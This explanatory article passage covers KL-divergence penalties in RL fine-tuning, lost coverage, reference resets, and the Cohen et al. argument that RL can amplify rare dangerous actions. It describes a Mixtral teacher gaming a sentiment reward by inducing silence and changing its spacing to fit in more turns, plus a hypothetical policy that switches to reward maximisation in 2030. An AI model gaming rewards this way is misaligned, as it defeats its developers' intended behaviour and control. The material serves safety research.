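The factor π(y) favours replies that are already common. Suppose the base model gives an excellent reply (reward 1) 20% of the time, a decent one (reward 0.95) 50% of the time, and 30 useless ones (reward 0) 1% of the time each. The average reward is 0.675. The excellent reply's score rises in proportion to 0.2 × 0.325 = 0.065, and the decent reply's in proportion to 0.5 × 0.275 = 0.1375. The decent reply's score rises so much faster that the excellent reply's share falls, even though the average reward goes up.

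Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct cases in which this loss becomes very large. The base model needs at most six tries to find the best reply, but during training the number of tries needed grows exponentially in 1/√ε, where ε is how close to the best possible reward the developer wants to get. Ignoring constants, that is about 22,000 tries for an ε of 0.01. Average reward rises as this happens, then stalls because the model hardly ever writes the reply it needs to learn from. Sampling a few replies from the base model and keeping the best would have worked.

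The theorem holds with exact gradients and with a KL penalty of any strength. Getting close to the best reward requires a weak penalty, which pulls the model back only after most of the damage is done. KL(π ‖ π₀) also averages over the replies the new model still writes, so replies that have disappeared barely affect it. Dropping a reply that the base model gave 20% of the time adds only −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats, to the KL.

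| Measure | Drops a good reply with a base probability of 20% | Raises a one-in-a-million reply to 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL(π ‖ π₀) | 0.22 nats | 1.06 nats |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.25 | 10,000 |
| New model's replies at least 1,000 times likelier under the new model | 0% | 10% |
| Base model's replies at least 1,000 times likelier under the base model | 20% | 0% |

The shop therefore needs to run the count in both directions. Sampling replies from the new chatbot can reveal ones the base model doesn't support, and sampling from the base model can reveal ones that were lost in training. The second count will also include bad replies that should be gone, so the shop also needs a way to judge quality.

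### Resetting the reference

Huang, Jiang and colleagues propose training in stages as a remedy. Each stage uses a strong KL penalty, measured from the model at the end of the previous stage instead of from the original base model. The penalty keeps each stage's improvement small and well-behaved, and the improvements add up.

If every stage comes close enough to its own optimum, each model in the sequence provably keeps at least half of the base model's probability of giving a best reply for most prompts (at least 79% of them with 100 stages). For simplified models that learn only a final layer on top of fixed features, versions of PPO and other algorithms meet this condition, and the number of training steps grows with 1/ε³ instead of exponentially. Large language models adjust all their layers, so the result gives reason to expect that resets will help them but doesn't guarantee it. Several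 developers already use resets, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi.

Resets protect replies that score well, whether or not they deserve to. If every stage reaches its optimum exactly, the model after t stages is proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(tηr(y)),

where η is 1/β for one stage. Twenty stages with β at 1 therefore have the same result as one stage with β at 0.05, which took the one-in-a-million reply to 99.8%. Each stage's KL divergence can look modest while the total distance from the base model keeps growing. This conclusion follows from the paper's formula, although its authors are concerned with reaching high reward and not with staying near the base model. A developer who uses resets should keep the original base model for the coverage check.

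### When the base model imitates people

So far the base model has been the standard of safe behaviour. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask what happens when the base model is only an imitation of the people developers actually trust.

A fine-tuned model can have a small KL divergence from its base model but a large one from the people the base model imitates. Suppose the shop's staff never pay a customer double, but the base model gives that action a probability of 0.5%. The base model is still an excellent imitation, since KL(staff ‖ base model) is only 0.005. A fine-tuned model that behaves exactly like the base model has a KL divergence of zero from it and an infinite one from the staff.

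Half a per cent may sound harmless, but Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable learner could make much more of it. Their argument has four premises:

1. In a new kind of situation, a careful Bayesian imitator can't rule out actions that its demonstrators would never take, because it hasn't seen enough to know.
2. Reinforcement learning can find those actions and make them common.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple, in the sense that a short computer program can describe them. "Search for whatever scores highest" is a short instruction, even if carrying it out takes enormous computing power.
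4. An imitator that prefers simple explanations is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour in a new situation.

The proof combines the premises by considering rival theories of how the staff behave. One theory might be that they follow the shop's usual practice. Another is that they follow it until the first request of 2030 and then do whatever maximises the reward. Both theories fit the log equally well until 2030, so no amount of data from before then counts against the second. It is less plausible only because it takes longer to state. If the extra clause takes 30 bits, the imitator gives the second theory about a billionth of the weight of the first. A fine-tuned model can then switch to maximising the reward in 2030 with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 21 nats, however long it runs afterwards.

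More training data helps only a little. The simplest "first time" events will already have happened, so the next one takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the description's length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They also assume that the reward is imperfect and that policies with nearly maximal reward are dangerous; the theorem would be good news if high reward did mean good behaviour.

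KL divergence is still better than some alternatives. If developers limited total variation distance instead, fine-tuning would make only the reward-maximising actions more likely, even if the base model imitated the staff perfectly. A finite KL divergence at least ensures that the fine-tuned model assigns zero probability to any action that has zero probability under the base model.

### The Mixtral experiment

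Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open model now far behind the frontier, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest. One copy played a teacher and another a student. After each of the student's turns, the teacher earned a reward based on how positive a small sentiment model scored the turn. The researchers capped the teacher's total KL divergence from the base model over a 256-token conversation at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

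The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty turn from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and many of these short turns fit into one conversation. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher used much of its allowance at the start to establish mutual silence, and continuing the silence then used almost none. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With a limit of 10 nats, it didn't have enough to change the spacing, and the student's turns were empty only part of the time. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the original model to the 10-nat teacher in 85% of cases and to the 20-nat teacher in 89%.

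A divergence budget of 10 nats lets a fine-tuned model always adopt a behaviour that the base model shows once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the fine-tuned teacher was further from human behaviour than from the base model's imitation of it. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, although the divergence per token was lower. Ten nats over 256 tokens is 0.04 per token, which looks negligible in a training log, so they advise developers to track the total.

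The experiment supports the first, second and fourth premises in one artificial setting. It doesn't test the third, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The experiment also used just seven training runs, and the researchers discarded one because the teacher had not learned to earn much reward.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of plausible theories about the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks a person instead.

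| Action | Theory A | Theory B | Theory C | Equal average | Pessimistic imitator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve the refund | 60% | 70% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Refuse it | 40% | 29% | 45% | 38% | 29% |
| Pay double | 0% | 1% | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 21% |

A fine-tuned model that pays double every time would have a KL divergence of 3.9 nats from the averaged imitator and an infinite divergence from the pessimistic one. As long as the true theory is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators do, so a KL limit measured from it is at least as strict as one measured from the demonstrators. In earlier work, Cohen and others proved that the chance of asking for help falls towards zero over time.

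Nobody knows how to build this imitator for a real language model. The exact version is impossible to compute, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend a small group of models as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic, since every member might share the same blind spot. The negative result is also idealised, because it concerns Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every computable explanation of the data. Cohen and colleagues argue that if the most careful imaginable reasoner has this problem, developers should expect it as real systems become more careful. This argument by analogy is plausible, but real networks may extrapolate differently.

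Most of the replies have been informal. In a LessWrong discussion that shares the paper's title, one commenter objected that the plan works only until somebody wants an AI to do what people can't. Another argued that a reward can apply more widely than examples of behaviour, because people can recognise a cured disease even if they could never have found the cure. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach would limit superhuman performance. The objection is to the performance a strict limit would give up, so it doesn't weaken their argument against relying on KL divergence.

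A third commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, in which tiny changes fool a classifier, and suggested penalising strangeness at several levels, from single tokens to a summary of the whole conversation. A comment on another forum thread, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, argues that the KL penalty keeps sentences natural but does little to restrain long-term plans. For example, a chatbot could explain in ordinary English why it is about to pay a customer double. Neither commenter offers experiments.

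### Overlap with a model and overlap with data

The meaning of the base model's probabilities depends on whether the base model wrote the replies that customers rated. If it did, it is the logging policy, and its probabilities are true propensities, apart from rounding errors. A ratio close to 1 then means that the base model often produced such replies, though a small log may still lack examples. χPO's guarantee assumes this situation.

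If the base model learned from replies that staff wrote, its probabilities are only estimates of what staff would do. Like any estimated propensity, they can be wrong. A crude model, for example, gave large refunds a 37% chance of approval even though staff always refused them. A language model still produces a probability where it has little or no data, and that probability doesn't show how many cases it is based on.

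Suppose the base model approves refunds for cancelled flights 40% of the time and the fine-tuned model 45%. The largest ratio is 1.125, the KL divergence is 0.005 nats, the chi-squared divergence is about 0.01, and the coverage profile is zero for any threshold above 1.125. The fine-tuned model therefore has almost perfect overlap with the base model. But the shop has never handled a flight refund, so the 40% came from other products or from pre-training text. Only records of real flight refunds and their outcomes could supply the missing overlap with data.
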